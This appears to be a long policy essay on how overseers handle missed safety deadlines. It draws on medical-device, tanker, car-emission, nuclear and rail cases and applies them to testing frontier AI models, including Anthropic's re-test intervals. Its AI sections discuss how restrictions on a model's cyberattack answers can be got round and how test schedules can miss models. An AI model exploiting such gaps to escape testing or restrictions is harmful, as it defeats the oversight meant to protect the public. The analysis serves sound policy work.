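The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, demands stronger clinical evidence than the older directives. Manufacturers of all but the simplest devices need a certificate from a "notified body", an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices. The notified bodies also had to qualify again under stricter rules, so few were available when demand was highest. Devices with certificates under the old directives had until 26 May 2024 to get new ones.

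When the Commission proposed more time in January 2023, it counted 22,793 old certificates that were due to expire by the deadline. By October 2022, the 36 notified bodies designated under the new rules had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. A shortage of assessors was partly to blame, but many manufacturers had also not yet applied. If the deadline had held, hospitals could have lost devices that worked well and had no ready substitute.

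Regulation (EU) 2023/607, adopted in March 2023, set new final dates based on the device's risk. Devices in the highest class, such as heart valves, and most implants in the class below have until 31 December 2027. Lower-risk devices, such as hearing aids, have until 31 December 2028. The EU gave the riskiest devices less time even though they usually take longest to assess, which makes sense if assessors deal with them first.

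To use the extra time, a manufacturer has to meet several conditions:

- The device still complies with the old directive, and its design and intended purpose have not changed significantly.
- The device does not present an unacceptable risk to health or safety.
- The manufacturer had a quality management system that met the new rules, and had applied to a notified body, by 26 May 2024.
- The manufacturer and the notified body had signed a written agreement by 26 September 2024.

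The new rules on monitoring devices in use and reporting serious incidents also apply to legacy devices during the transition.

The application deadlines were the cleverest part of this design because they separated two explanations that owners of untested systems tend to mix up: the owner did nothing, or the assessor was busy. A manufacturer that did nothing lost the extension in 2024, three or four years before the final date, while one that applied on time did not lose its product over an assessor's delays. An authority could check which explanation was true by asking for two documents.

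The monitoring and reporting duties and the ban on unacceptable risk are the conditions that directly affect patients' safety, whereas filing an application does not make a heart valve safer. The ban is hard to enforce in advance because an authority needs evidence that a device is dangerous before it can act, and the new assessment is partly meant to find dangers that nobody has noticed. A device with a defect that its weak clinical evidence failed to reveal could meet every condition until patients are hurt.

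The ban on significant design changes prevents a manufacturer from using an old certificate to sell what is really a new product. But it can also discourage improvements, much like the AI Act's exemption, though here the problem ends in 2027 or 2028.

The final dates are still more than a year away, so it is not yet clear whether the extension will succeed. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader revision of the device rules, which would replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews. Assessors would then have fewer renewals to do and more time for first assessments. The quality of the periodic reviews would also matter more, because certificates would no longer expire automatically.

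### Old tankers and the Prestige

Single-hull oil tankers posed a different problem because their owners could not meet the new requirement without rebuilding them. A double hull puts a space between the cargo and the sea, so a minor collision or grounding is less likely to cause a spill. International rules had required double hulls on new tankers since the 1990s and let owners retire older ships gradually.

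In December 1999 the *Erika*, a 24-year-old single-hull tanker, broke apart off Brittany. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that sets shipping rules, responded in 2001 by setting earlier retirement dates for single-hull tankers and introducing the Condition Assessment Scheme. Tankers of the oldest designs had to pass an assessment under the scheme to keep trading after 2005, and a later group had to pass one to keep trading after 2010.

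Under the scheme, surveyors examine the hull structure at close range and measure the thickness of the steel to find corrosion. The country whose flag the ship flies reviews their report and decides whether to issue a statement of compliance. The scheme requires better evidence that an old ship still meets the existing structural standard, but does not make that standard stricter.

This condition addressed structural failure, an important hazard of old tankers and the one that had destroyed the *Erika*. Closer inspection could reduce the danger from ageing steel, but it did not replace the double hull, which mainly protects against leaks when a ship hits something. Even a sound single hull can still leak when a ship hits a rock.

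In November 2002 the *Prestige*, another single-hull tanker, suffered structural damage in a storm off Spain, broke in two and sank. It was 26 years old and carried about 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Condition Assessment Scheme did not yet apply to it. The accident showed that the scheme's start date was too late, but not whether its closer inspections would have found the weakness.

The IMO tightened the rules in December 2003, with effect from April 2005. It moved the final date for the oldest designs from 2007 to 2005, and for most other single-hull tankers from 2015 to 2010. Those other tankers had to pass the scheme from the age of 15. Single-hull tankers above a certain size could no longer carry the heaviest oils, which are especially hard to clean up. The EU had already banned single-hull tankers carrying these oils from its ports in October 2003.

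The cargo ban is in some ways a better compensating measure than the inspection. It works even if the surveyor makes a mistake, because lighter oil usually does less lasting damage if the ship breaks up. The ban is also easier to check, since a port official can look at the cargo documents but cannot easily measure the steel in a loaded tank.

Flag states could let some ships that passed the scheme keep trading after 2010, but only until 2015 or until the ship turned 25, whichever came first. Other countries could refuse these ships entry to their ports. This safeguard was important because a flag state earns fees from the ships on its register, while most of the damage from a spill falls on another country's coast.

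### What makes a condition effective

A compensating measure should reduce the hazard that the new test checks for. Otherwise it may add work for the owner without making anyone safer. Paperwork such as the device manufacturers' applications helps prove progress, but an overseer should not count it as protection.

The overseer must also be able to check the measure without relying on the owner's word. An overseer can easily check a ban on a certain cargo, but not a promise to avoid unacceptable risk. If the measure only works when done well, as with a hull survey, someone who does not profit from the system's continued use should review the result.

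Finally, the permission should lapse automatically if the owner misses a condition. If the overseer has to decide to withdraw it, the owner can ask for more time just when stopping the system would be most disruptive. Under the medical device rules, for example, a manufacturer without a signed agreement in September 2024 lost the extension, and nobody had to prove that its device was dangerous.

As an example, the overseer adopts a stricter test in month three for the invented AI model from the first section. Under this test, the model may answer no more than 1% of restricted questions about cyberattacks. Testers ask 300 questions and the model answers 10, or about 3.3%.

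A model whose true rate of answering such questions is 1% would answer three on average, but by chance it would answer more than three in about a third of tests. With a pass mark of six, it would pass about 97% of the time. Measurement error could therefore justify allowing six answers but not ten. Raising the pass mark to ten would give the developer extra time, and the overseer should say so and set an end date. With 3,000 questions, a similar margin for chance would allow about 40 answers, or 1.3%, so a longer test would leave less room to disagree about the margin.

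A looser pass mark is probably the wrong choice here. Every milligram of NOx a car doesn't emit makes the air slightly cleaner, so a car emitting 168 mg/km is much better than one emitting 750. But an attacker may need only one useful answer and can keep rephrasing the question, so reducing the share of answered questions from 10% to 3.3% might slow the attacker by only an hour. A looser mark would be more useful for harms that add up across many users, such as mistakes in sorting job applications.

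For the cyberattack problem, the overseer could let the model stay in use if the developer limits the risky functions to verified security researchers. Ordinary customers could still use it to write letters or summarise documents. The overseer can check the restriction by opening an ordinary account and trying to use the blocked functions. Closer monitoring could also help, but only if it detects the relevant misuse and someone suspends the account quickly, since a monthly report on suspicious activity would do little about an attack that takes a day.

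Suppose the restrictions cut the hazard by 80%, and the hazard doubles every four months, as in one column of the table in the section on risk. A six-month gap accumulates 10.6 units of hazard without restrictions and 2.1 with restrictions from the first day, which is less than the 3.9 units of an unrestricted three-month gap. If the developer takes a month to introduce the restrictions, the six-month total is 3.0. The overseer should therefore require the restrictions immediately, even if it allows months for the permanent fix.

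The 80% estimate is the weakest part of this calculation. Removing 80% of the users might remove much less than 80% of the danger, because a determined attacker will try harder than anyone else to get verified or steal a verified account. The developer should have to support its estimate by having skilled testers try to get around the restrictions. If it cannot, the overseer should assume a smaller reduction and set an earlier deadline.

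Restrictions also give the developer a reason to finish sooner, because it earns more once the model passes and it can switch a popular function back on. A developer that can sell the full model during the grace period loses nothing by finishing late. The permission might require the developer to show a working fix by month five and pass the new test by month six. If it missed either date, the verified researchers would lose access as well, and the developer would have to reapply with new evidence to restore it.

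## When the deadline arrives and the test is still unmet

A permission that lapses when a deadline is missed only works if the overseer lets it lapse. By then customers depend on the system, and stopping it hurts people who had nothing to do with the delay. Of four overseers that had to decide what to do in this situation, only Japan's nuclear regulator held to its deadline, for counter-terrorism facilities in 2019. The other three were the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on car exhausts in 1972, the NRC on possible cracks in a reactor in 2001, and Congress on automatic train controls in 2015.

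### The carmakers' extra year

In December 1970 Congress required cars from the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. No manufacturer could yet build such cars, and Congress hoped the deadline would force them to develop the technology. It also let the head of the EPA suspend the standards once, for one year. He could do so only if a suspension was essential to the public interest, the companies had made all good-faith efforts, and they had shown that effective technology would not be available in time. He could not suspend the standards if a study by the National Academy of Sciences or other information indicated that the technology was available.

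Five manufacturers applied in the spring of 1972, and William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused them all in May. Four of them went to court. The D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) describes the evidence, which was poor on both sides. Of about 500 test cars, only one had met the new limits, and none had been driven 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to comply. The EPA had therefore predicted what the 1975 cars would emit, mainly by multiplying emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor.

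The EPA predicted a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor. For Ford, the EPA's factors were about 0.8, so it expected the cars to get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, its predicted emissions at 50,000 miles would be 0.22 grams per mile with the EPA's factor and 0.68 with the Academy's. The legal limit was 0.41, so the car would pass with the EPA's factor and fail with the Academy's.

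The court compared the two mistakes the EPA could make. If the EPA refused the suspension and the cars then failed the test, it would in theory have the power to shut down the industry. The judges noted that about one American job in seven depended on car production and said this power would "undoubtedly never be exercised". They expected the EPA to relax the limits at the last minute. That would hurt Ford, which was ahead of General Motors with catalytic converters, devices that burn off pollutants in the exhaust. Ford would have prepared for a strict limit, and its cars would perform worse than those of rivals that had done less.

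If the EPA granted the suspension and the technology turned out to be ready, people would breathe dirtier air than necessary. The Academy expected a one-year suspension to have little effect on air quality, because 1974 cars already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. The court added that refusing the suspension could increase pollution, because drivers might keep their older, dirtier cars if the 1975 cars were expensive and stalled on cold mornings.

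George Allen, an EPA official, had argued the opposite at the hearings. He said the EPA could correct a wrong refusal later by relaxing the standard, but probably could not correct a wrong suspension once manufacturers had relied on it. It is usually wise to choose the mistake that can be undone, but the court answered that a late correction would itself harm the company that had tried hardest. Allen's approach also gives companies a reason to fail, because failing would get the standard relaxed.

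The court required the companies to show that the technology was more likely than not unavailable, and accepted their test results as enough. The EPA then had to show that its prediction method was reliable. The judges reasoned that each side should prove what it knew best, and that the standard of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. The EPA had not estimated its margin of error, and it had based its prediction on one Ford, one Chrysler and a hypothetical General Motors car.

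The court sent the case back to the EPA for a new decision within 60 days. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He said he did not know enough about deterioration factors to judge the EPA's statistics, and would have required the EPA to let opponents challenge its method before it decided. His criticism is fair, since judges can also make mistakes when they assess an engineer's prediction.

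### What the year bought

Ruckelshaus granted the suspension in April 1973 but set interim limits, for reasons given in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). The hydrocarbon limit would be 0.9 grams per mile in California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. He believed this limit would require a catalyst on every car sold there. The limit in the other states would be 1.5 grams per mile, half of what was allowed in 1974, and most models could meet it without a catalyst.

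The technology had improved a lot since Ruckelshaus's refusal. Six General Motors test cars had completed 50,000 miles, and three met the 1975 standards. Ruckelshaus thought that models accounting for 66% of sales would almost certainly pass. He now worried mainly about production, because the industry would have to make and fit more than ten million catalysts in the first year. He might have dismissed this warning if it had come only from carmakers, but two suppliers of catalyst components also gave it, even though a delay would cost them money. An overseer judging a claim that compliance is impossible should look for witnesses who would lose money from a delay.

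Extending the 1974 limit of 3.0 grams per mile would have allowed 2.59 grams more than the 1975 standard. The national interim limit cut that excess by 1.5 grams, or 58%. Introducing catalysts in California first also gave manufacturers experience with them without risking a failure across their whole production.

Catalytic converters arrived in 1975, and Legal Planet's *Weakening Vehicle Standards Ignores Decades of Successful Innovation* (2018) credits the strict standards for them. The court had called a limited suspension a "safety valve" that would make the final 1976 deadline easier to enforce, but Congress and the EPA postponed that deadline several times. Cars did not have to meet the original hydrocarbon limit until 1980 or the carbon monoxide limit until 1981.

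### When a wrong extension cannot be undone

The court's comparison fits the first section's threshold for stopping a system, *S* / (*S* + *L*). For the cars, *S* was the disruption of a major industry and *L* was a modest amount of extra pollution. If *S* had been nine times *L*, refusing the suspension would have made sense only if the EPA was more than 90% sure the companies could comply. For a reactor, the same method can lead to the opposite decision, because *L* can be so much larger than *S* that even a small chance of danger justifies stopping.

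Pollution also does some permanent harm, and the court acknowledged that a wrong suspension might have "irretrievable ecological costs". It accepted them because they were small and limited to one year's cars. So even when a harm is irreversible, the overseer still has to ask how large it could be and whether anything limits it.

Irreversibility matters for another reason when the possible harm is very large, as it is with reactors. Allen's argument for choosing the correctable mistake is strong here, although it was weak for cars. An overseer who stops a safe system can restart it once the test results arrive, having lost only the time in between. If the overseer lets an unsafe system run and there is an accident, the results come too late to help.

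The burden of proof should also be different. The carmakers and the EPA disagreed about whether cars could meet the standard, but everyone knew roughly how much pollution a 1974 car caused. When a reactor or an AI model misses a safety test, the harm is unknown, and the operator usually has most of the relevant information. By the court's reasoning, the operator should then have to prove that continued use is safe, and to a higher standard than "more likely than not". Citing the case to argue that regulators must prove danger before refusing an extension ignores the reasons for the court's decision.

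Some extensions are also easier to withdraw than others. A company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own servers, but it can't get back every copy of a model whose parameters it has published. An overseer could therefore reasonably let one company keep running its model for a month before a late test, while refusing to let another publish the parameters of an identical model.

### Davis-Besse

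In 2001, inspectors found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of an American reactor's pressure vessel. If a crack ran all the way round a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could eject the nozzle, and the reactor would lose cooling water. In August the NRC asked operators of similar plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or to explain why running longer was safe. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to shut down for refuelling anyway.

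NRC staff drafted an order on 21 November to shut down Davis-Besse. Eight days later they accepted a compromise that let the plant run until 16 February if it took compensating measures. One was an additional dedicated operator in the control room, who might help after a pipe broke but would not slow the growth of a crack.

The inspection found cracked nozzles. On 7 March, workers also found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the cracks, probably for several years, and eaten through six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water. The lining had not been designed to withstand the pressure and had begun to bulge. The plant stayed shut for two years.

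### Criticism of the decision, and the staff's defence

The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, criticised the decision in December 2002. Meserve (2003), a reply that NRC chairman Richard Meserve wrote for the agency's five commissioners, quotes all five of the Inspector General's findings:

- The wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision.
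- The deadline of 31 December had no scientific basis, so the staff could not explain why it was safer than 1 January.
- The NRC seemed to require absolute proof of danger before it would shut down a plant.
- The director responsible for the draft order said he had never intended to issue it, because he lacked a legal basis.
- The staff had not fully understood the compensating measures or documented the reasons for their decision.

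The commissioners partly accepted the last finding and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". They said the relevant experts had agreed unanimously that the cracks posed no significant safety concern before 16 February. The NRC's original request had explicitly allowed operators to justify a later date, and the cracks were the size and type the staff had predicted. The staff did not know about the corrosion, and the commissioners thought it unfair to judge them by what they learned afterwards. The commissioners also said the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified the delay.

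This is a good defence of the staff's judgement about cracks but a weaker one of the extension, because an inspection can reveal problems that nobody was looking for. The staff estimated the risk from the fault they knew about and treated it as the risk of postponing the inspection. According to GAO, the NRC's resident inspectors had already seen boric acid on the lid and air monitors clogged with it, but they did not realise what this meant and did not fully report it to colleagues who might have understood it.

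GAO also criticised the risk calculation. Its consultants concluded that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and even the NRC's own figure was higher than the NRC generally accepted. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down, so its staff used the guidance for changing a plant's licence, and did not always follow it. They took more than a year to publish their reasons. The NRC (2004) replied that GAO's draft did not give a balanced account.

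NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, argues that the inspection confirmed the concerns behind the abandoned order. That is partly true. The staff had expected cracks and leaks, and the inspection found both, but no one had predicted the cavity.

The extension lasted 47 days, and the cavity had been growing for years, so an inspection in December would have found nearly the same damage. The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage during the last year of operation at about 6 in 1,000. If that risk was spread evenly over the year, the chance during the 47 days was about 1 in 1,300, but the last weeks were probably the most dangerous because the remaining steel was thinnest then. No one was hurt, but that is not evidence that the decision was sound.

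The staff also relied on information from FirstEnergy, the company that wanted the delay. In 2003 the commissioners wrote that the Inspector General did not challenge the staff's assessment of that information. But in 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC about the condition of the reactor lid. The staff could therefore have assessed the company's information correctly and still reached the wrong answer.

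An overseer may also need a test's results to enforce the deadline for that test. The NRC acknowledged that it could not base an order on a breach of the plant's technical specifications without a known leak, and finding a leak under the boric acid required the inspection that FirstEnergy wanted to postpone. Without the inspection, the NRC could order a shutdown only on the ground that it no longer had reasonable assurance of safety. An overseer that lacks this power, or hesitates to use it, will tend to grant extensions to the operators it knows least about.

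### Automatic train control

Positive train control (PTC) automatically slows or stops a train if the driver goes too fast or passes a stop signal. American accident investigators had wanted something like it since 1970. In September 2008, a commuter train whose driver was distracted by text messages collided with a freight train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, killing 25 people. Congress then required PTC by the end of 2015 on lines that carried regular passenger trains or certain toxic cargoes.

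In September 2015, GAO reported that 20 of the 29 railways it had reviewed expected to be one to five years late. ISHN's *Railroads get delay on safety system* (2015) reports that freight companies had spent about $6 billion, but that none would finish that year. The railways blamed tight budgets and technical problems, and warned that they might have to stop running trains. In October, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that met certain conditions.

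Within months, several companies asked for the extra two years, according to DeSmog's *Positive Train Control, Critical Rail Safety Improvement, Delayed for Decades* (2016), an article on an environmental campaign site. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that by early 2018 PTC was working on 45% of track owned by freight railways and 24% of track owned by passenger railways. That September, only eight of 40 railways expected to finish by the end of the year without an extension, according to Route Fifty's *Decade-Old Rail Safety Measure Will Take Longer to Implement* (2018).

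The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) judged that positive train control (PTC) could have prevented at least three fatal accidents that happened between the original and final deadlines.

| Date | Place | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Panhandle, Texas | Two freight trains collided head-on after one passed a stop signal | 3 |
| December 2017 | DuPont, Washington | A passenger train entered a 30 mph curve at nearly 80 mph | 3 |
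| February 2018 | Cayce, South Carolina | A passenger train was misrouted into a parked freight train | 2 |

These eight deaths are a minimum, because the table may not include every preventable accident. A larger figure often cited in this debate, 23 deaths in 22 preventable accidents, appears in Sumwalt (2018), testimony to Congress by the NTSB's chairman. That count starts from the passing of the 2008 law, so it includes many people who died before the original deadline, eight of them in a derailment in Philadelphia in May 2015. It also covers only completed investigations, so it excludes the Cayce accident, which happened 11 days before the testimony.

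The Cayce accident is a complicated example. The signals on that stretch of track were off because workers were upgrading them for PTC, and a crew had left a switch in the wrong position. A working PTC system could have prevented the accident, but so could running trains slowly while the signals were off. Replacing an old safeguard can create a temporary danger, so the overseer should require extra precautions during the replacement.

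Refusing any extension in 2015 would probably have done more harm than good. The NTSB estimated that PTC could have saved 303 lives over 50 years, or about six a year (CNN, 2019). If most commuter trains had stopped, many passengers would have driven to work instead, which is far more dangerous per mile. A shutdown could also have interrupted deliveries of water treatment chemicals, which travel by rail. The more serious mistake was letting the railways fall behind over the previous seven years, which left Congress with only bad choices.

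The railroads met the last deadline. By the end of December 2020, PTC was operating on all of the roughly 57,500 route miles where the law required it.

### Sendai

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which adopted stricter rules in July 2013. Among other things, each reactor needed a separate emergency facility with its own control room, pumps and power supply, so that staff could keep the reactor cool if terrorists crashed an aircraft into the plant. The NRA first gave all operators until July 2018. It later changed the deadline to five years after it approved the detailed construction plans for each reactor's other safety upgrades. For unit 1 of the Sendai plant, in southern Japan, the new deadline was 17 March 2020.

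In April 2019, Kyushu Electric, which runs Sendai, and two other companies told the NRA that they would miss their deadlines, in Sendai's case by about a year. They said the construction was larger and harder than they had expected. A week later, the NRA refused to give them more time. Its chairman, Toyoshi Fuketa, said the companies had been too optimistic about their schedules and that the NRA could not overlook reactors running in breach of the rules.

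Kyushu Electric shut down Sendai 1 on 16 March 2020, one day before the deadline, and unit 2 in May. It completed the facility for unit 1 in November, restarted the reactor that month and returned it to commercial operation in December. The work finished about eight months late instead of the estimated twelve. The refusal to extend the deadline may have sped it up, though the estimate could also have included some slack.

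Sendai 1 produces about 650 million kilowatt-hours in a month at full power. If replacing that electricity with gas and coal cost 7 yen more per kilowatt-hour, the shutdown cost about 4.5 billion yen a month, or roughly $40 million. The reactor would have been off for about two months anyway for its regular inspection, which Kyushu Electric carried out during the shutdown. The refusal therefore added around six months to the outage and, by this rough estimate, cost 27 billion yen.

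The shutdown was expensive protection against a rare event. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about 22 trillion yen. If an attack that the new facility would have stopped caused similar damage, the shutdown would be worth its cost only if the chance of such an attack during the six months without the facility was at least about 1 in 800. The chance was probably much lower. Sendai 1 had also already run without the facility since 2015.

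The court in the car case might well have granted the extension if it had considered only this one reactor. The better argument for the refusal is its effect on other deadlines. The NRA had already given the industry more time once, and a second postponement would have given every operator reason to expect the date to move whenever enough of them were late.

| | Car emissions | Davis-Besse | Train control | Sendai 1 |
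|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 1975 model year | 31 December 2001 | 31 December 2015 | 17 March 2020 |
| Why it was missed | New technology not ready for mass production | Owner wanted to wait for refuelling | Cost, technical problems, slow start | Owner underestimated the work |
| Decision | One-year suspension with interim limits | 47 more days with compensating measures | Three more years, and up to two more with conditions | No extension |
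| What followed | Catalysts in 1975; full standards in 1980 and 1981 | Severe corrosion found; two-year shutdown | At least eight preventable deaths; completed in 2020 | Eight-month shutdown |

### Why operators wait

An operator has to decide years in advance how much to spend on meeting a deadline. Let *c* be the extra cost of finishing on time instead of late, *F* the loss if the overseer enforces the deadline against an unprepared operator, and *q* the probability of an extension. Preparing is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)*F* > *c*.

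If finishing on time costs an extra $20 million and a shutdown would cost $100 million, the operator should prepare as long as it thinks an extension is less than 80% likely. If it saw the overseer extend the last deadline and now thinks another extension is 90% likely, waiting is cheaper, because the expected loss is only $10 million.

A harsher penalty may not make an operator prepare. Suppose an unprepared operator would now lose $300 million. If the chance of an extension stayed at 90%, the expected loss from waiting would rise to $30 million, enough to make the operator prepare. But the overseer will be more reluctant to impose such a large penalty. If the operator now sees a 95% chance of an extension, the expected loss is $15 million and it waits again. The judges in the car case recognized this problem when they said that the EPA would never use its power to shut down the industry.

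Operators can also make enforcement harder by missing a deadline together. In 2015, Congress could have stopped one unprepared railway, but not most of them. Each railway that fell behind made an extension more likely for the others, whether or not it intended to. When the deadline moved, companies that had finished early had paid for the equipment sooner and gained nothing by it, which is what the court feared would happen to Ford. The EU's late postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties put well-prepared providers at the same disadvantage.

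The NRA had two advantages over Congress. Japan had run for almost two years without any nuclear power after September 2013, so everyone knew it could manage without Sendai. Each reactor also had its own deadline, so the NRA had to stop only one or two at a time. An overseer who expects many operators to be late could likewise give them different dates, starting with those whose customers have alternatives. This takes no extra resources, and once the overseer refuses the first extension, all the other operators can see that it will enforce their dates too.

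Refusing every extension punishes some operators for delays that are nobody's fault, such as a fire at the only supplier, without improving their preparation. It would be better for the overseer to publish in advance which reasons justify an extension and what evidence it will accept. Without such guidance, the two sides in the Davis-Besse negotiation settled on a date halfway between the ones they wanted.

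### Milestones

An overseer who waits until the deadline to check progress can only choose between an extension and a shutdown. Earlier checks allow smaller responses. In its 2015 report on positive train control (PTC), GAO recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration, which oversees rail safety, plan how to hold the railways accountable for continued progress.

The law that extended the PTC deadline did this better than the original one. To get time beyond 2018, a railway had to have installed all its PTC hardware, acquired the radio spectrum it needed, trained its employees and begun running the system. GAO notes that the regulator had to grant an extension to any railway that met these conditions and asked for one. This protected qualifying railways from arbitrary refusal and made clear to the others what they still had to do.

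Milestones work less well when the slowest steps are not the easiest to count. A railway can count radio masts, but it needs months of field tests to make trains, track equipment and other companies' systems work together. GAO found that as many as two-thirds of the 29 commuter railways might not have left enough time for key steps such as testing positive train control (PTC) on trains in regular service. For an AI developer, buying computers for an evaluation would be a poor milestone. Running a tenth of the new test on the current model by a set date would be much better, because the developer would also learn how far the model is from passing.

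### Rising fees

A fee for each month of delay is easier to impose than a shutdown, so operators are more likely to believe the overseer will impose it. In the example above, waiting saves the operator $20 million. A fee of $3 million a month that is sure to be charged would outweigh that saving, since it costs $36 million over a year. A $100 million shutdown that the overseer will order only one time in ten has an expected cost of $10 million, so the operator would still expect to gain by waiting.

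The fee should start low, so that an operator held up briefly by bad luck pays little, and then rise to make longer delays unprofitable. If delay saves an operator $2 million a month, and the fee is $1 million in the first month, $2 million in the second and $3 million in the third, the operator loses money by waiting beyond the second month.

The United States has used such fees for heavy engines. In 1977 Congress let manufacturers sell certain engines that missed an emission standard if they paid a penalty for each one. The penalty was meant to remove their financial advantage over competitors who complied, and to increase over time. In January 2012 the EPA set an interim penalty of up to $1,919 per engine for Navistar, whose large truck engines did not meet the latest limit on nitrogen oxides. Navistar was the renamed International Harvester, the company from the 1973 case. Competitors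 who had paid to develop compliant engines sued, and the same court struck the rule down that June because the EPA had adopted it without first asking for public comment. In its final rule, the EPA set the maximum penalty for these engines at $3,775, nearly twice the interim maximum.

The case suggests that the fee is hard to set, and that competitors can help because they know what compliance costs. If the fee is too low, companies can cheaply ignore the standard.

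Fees suit small, widespread harms that can be compensated. They are poorly suited to the danger at Davis-Besse, because paying $1 million a month does not make a plant less likely to have an accident. A rich AI company might also willingly pay the fees for several months to keep a popular product on the market. When the possible harm is very large, an overseer should combine any fees with measures that reduce the hazard.

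### Partial restrictions

Restrictions on use, like those in the previous section's AI example, reduce both the hazard and the operator's income. After the fatal Philadelphia derailment, the Federal Railroad Administration ordered Amtrak to use an older automatic speed control on the approach to the curve where the train had crashed. This protected against excessive speed there, one of the dangers positive train control (PTC) was meant to prevent, and did not require months of work.

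Congress could have used the same approach across the country in 2015 by requiring trains without PTC to slow down well before sharp curves, or by keeping the most toxic cargoes off unequipped lines near cities. Trains would have run late and the railways would have lost some business, but no one would have had to close the network. A railway could have gone back to full speed on a line as soon as it equipped that line, so its investment would have started to pay off right away.

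Restrictions that tighten on dates announced in advance are more credible than a single shutdown date, because the overseer never has to impose a huge loss in one step. For example, the overseer could cut train speeds by 10% in the first quarter after the deadline, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. The operator will still complain at each step, but will have less reason to expect the overseer to give in.

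Restricting operation doesn't work for every system. A reactor running at half power still contains nearly all of its radioactive material, so Davis-Besse could not have made its cracked nozzles safe by producing less electricity. If no restriction would reduce the hazard enough, the overseer must still choose between an extension and a shutdown.

It then matters whether the system keeps running or stops if nobody acts. Davis-Besse would have kept running unless the NRC issued an order, so the staff had to justify a shutdown. At Sendai, the rule prohibited operation after 17 March, so Kyushu Electric had to ask for an exception and justify it. Under a rule like Japan's, a system that hasn't been shown to be safe stops running if the overseer is unsure or slow.

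## How often frontier AI developers re-test their models

Frontier AI developers mostly set their own testing deadlines, unlike the carmakers, reactor owners and railways in the last section, which missed deadlines set by a legislature or regulator. A developer publishes a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, when it tests for them, and what it will do if a model has them. The developer can rewrite the framework, so the test interval can change before the next test is due.

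### Calendar intervals and re-test triggers

Tests can be due at a calendar interval, such as every six months, or whenever a re-test trigger occurs, however little time has passed. The best-known trigger is growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. It is roughly the amount of computing power that a fixed, older method would have needed to produce an equally good model. In an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a developer uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute rises ninefold.

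If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, it takes about 7.6 months to grow fourfold. A developer that tests every six months or at every fourfold rise, whichever comes first, would then always test at six months. If progress doubled in speed, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and reach the fourfold trigger after 3.8 months. A developer that tested only every six months would then see ninefold growth between tests. The fourfold trigger therefore matters most when progress speeds up unexpectedly.

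Testing at fixed calendar intervals can miss entire models. The AI developer Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A developer that tested only on 1 July and 1 January could have trained all three and used them internally between tests.

A compute trigger misses improvements that need no new training, such as better prompts and tools. It also measures general performance, so it could miss a model that gains one dangerous skill without getting much better overall. Developers have to estimate effective compute themselves, which makes the trigger hard for outsiders to check.

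Neither schedule requires a re-test when the test becomes stricter. In the invented example from the first section, the new test in month three changes neither the calendar deadline nor the model's effective compute. The developer would need a separate rule, such as running each new test on every deployed model within a month of adopting the test.

### A round that was three days late

Anthropic's policy is the best documented case, because the company has published every version since September 2023 and explained the changes. The first version required an evaluation at every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. It also said that a model should pass only if it would still be below the danger level with six times as much effective compute. Since the next test was due after a fourfold rise, this buffer left a factor of 1.5 to spare.

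The buffer was good design, like the margin aircraft engineers leave between inspections for cracks. But it required Anthropic to predict what a model could do with six times as much effective compute, and Anthropic could not predict this with confidence.

In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported in its online log of policy changes that it had fallen short of the policy in several ways. Its latest round of evaluations had finished three days after the three-month limit. Its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk, and said the three extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation.

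The delay was trivial. With the 25% margin that American reactors have, Anthropic could have been about 23 days late without breaking any rule. It had no such margin and could have solved the problem by adding one, but instead it doubled the interval to six months and clarified how to measure it. Measuring from the end of one round of tests to the end of the next is awkward, because a team has to guess how long the tests will take before it knows when to start.

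Anthropic lengthened the interval mainly because testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. This is a serious argument, because running a test more often does not reveal the faults it misses, as the partial valve test showed, and a rushed evaluation with poor elicitation misses a lot. If the extra three months produced much better tests, the change was probably worth it. However, Anthropic's explanation gives no figures for how much the tests improved, and the drawback of a longer interval becomes more serious if the hazard grows.

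The same revision replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how capabilities would grow. Anthropic thus allowed more time between tests while giving up the margin that had made the longer wait safe. Either change alone would have been easier to defend. A cheap automated test every three months and a thorough evaluation every six would have kept some of the protection without rushing evaluators.

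### Risk Reports

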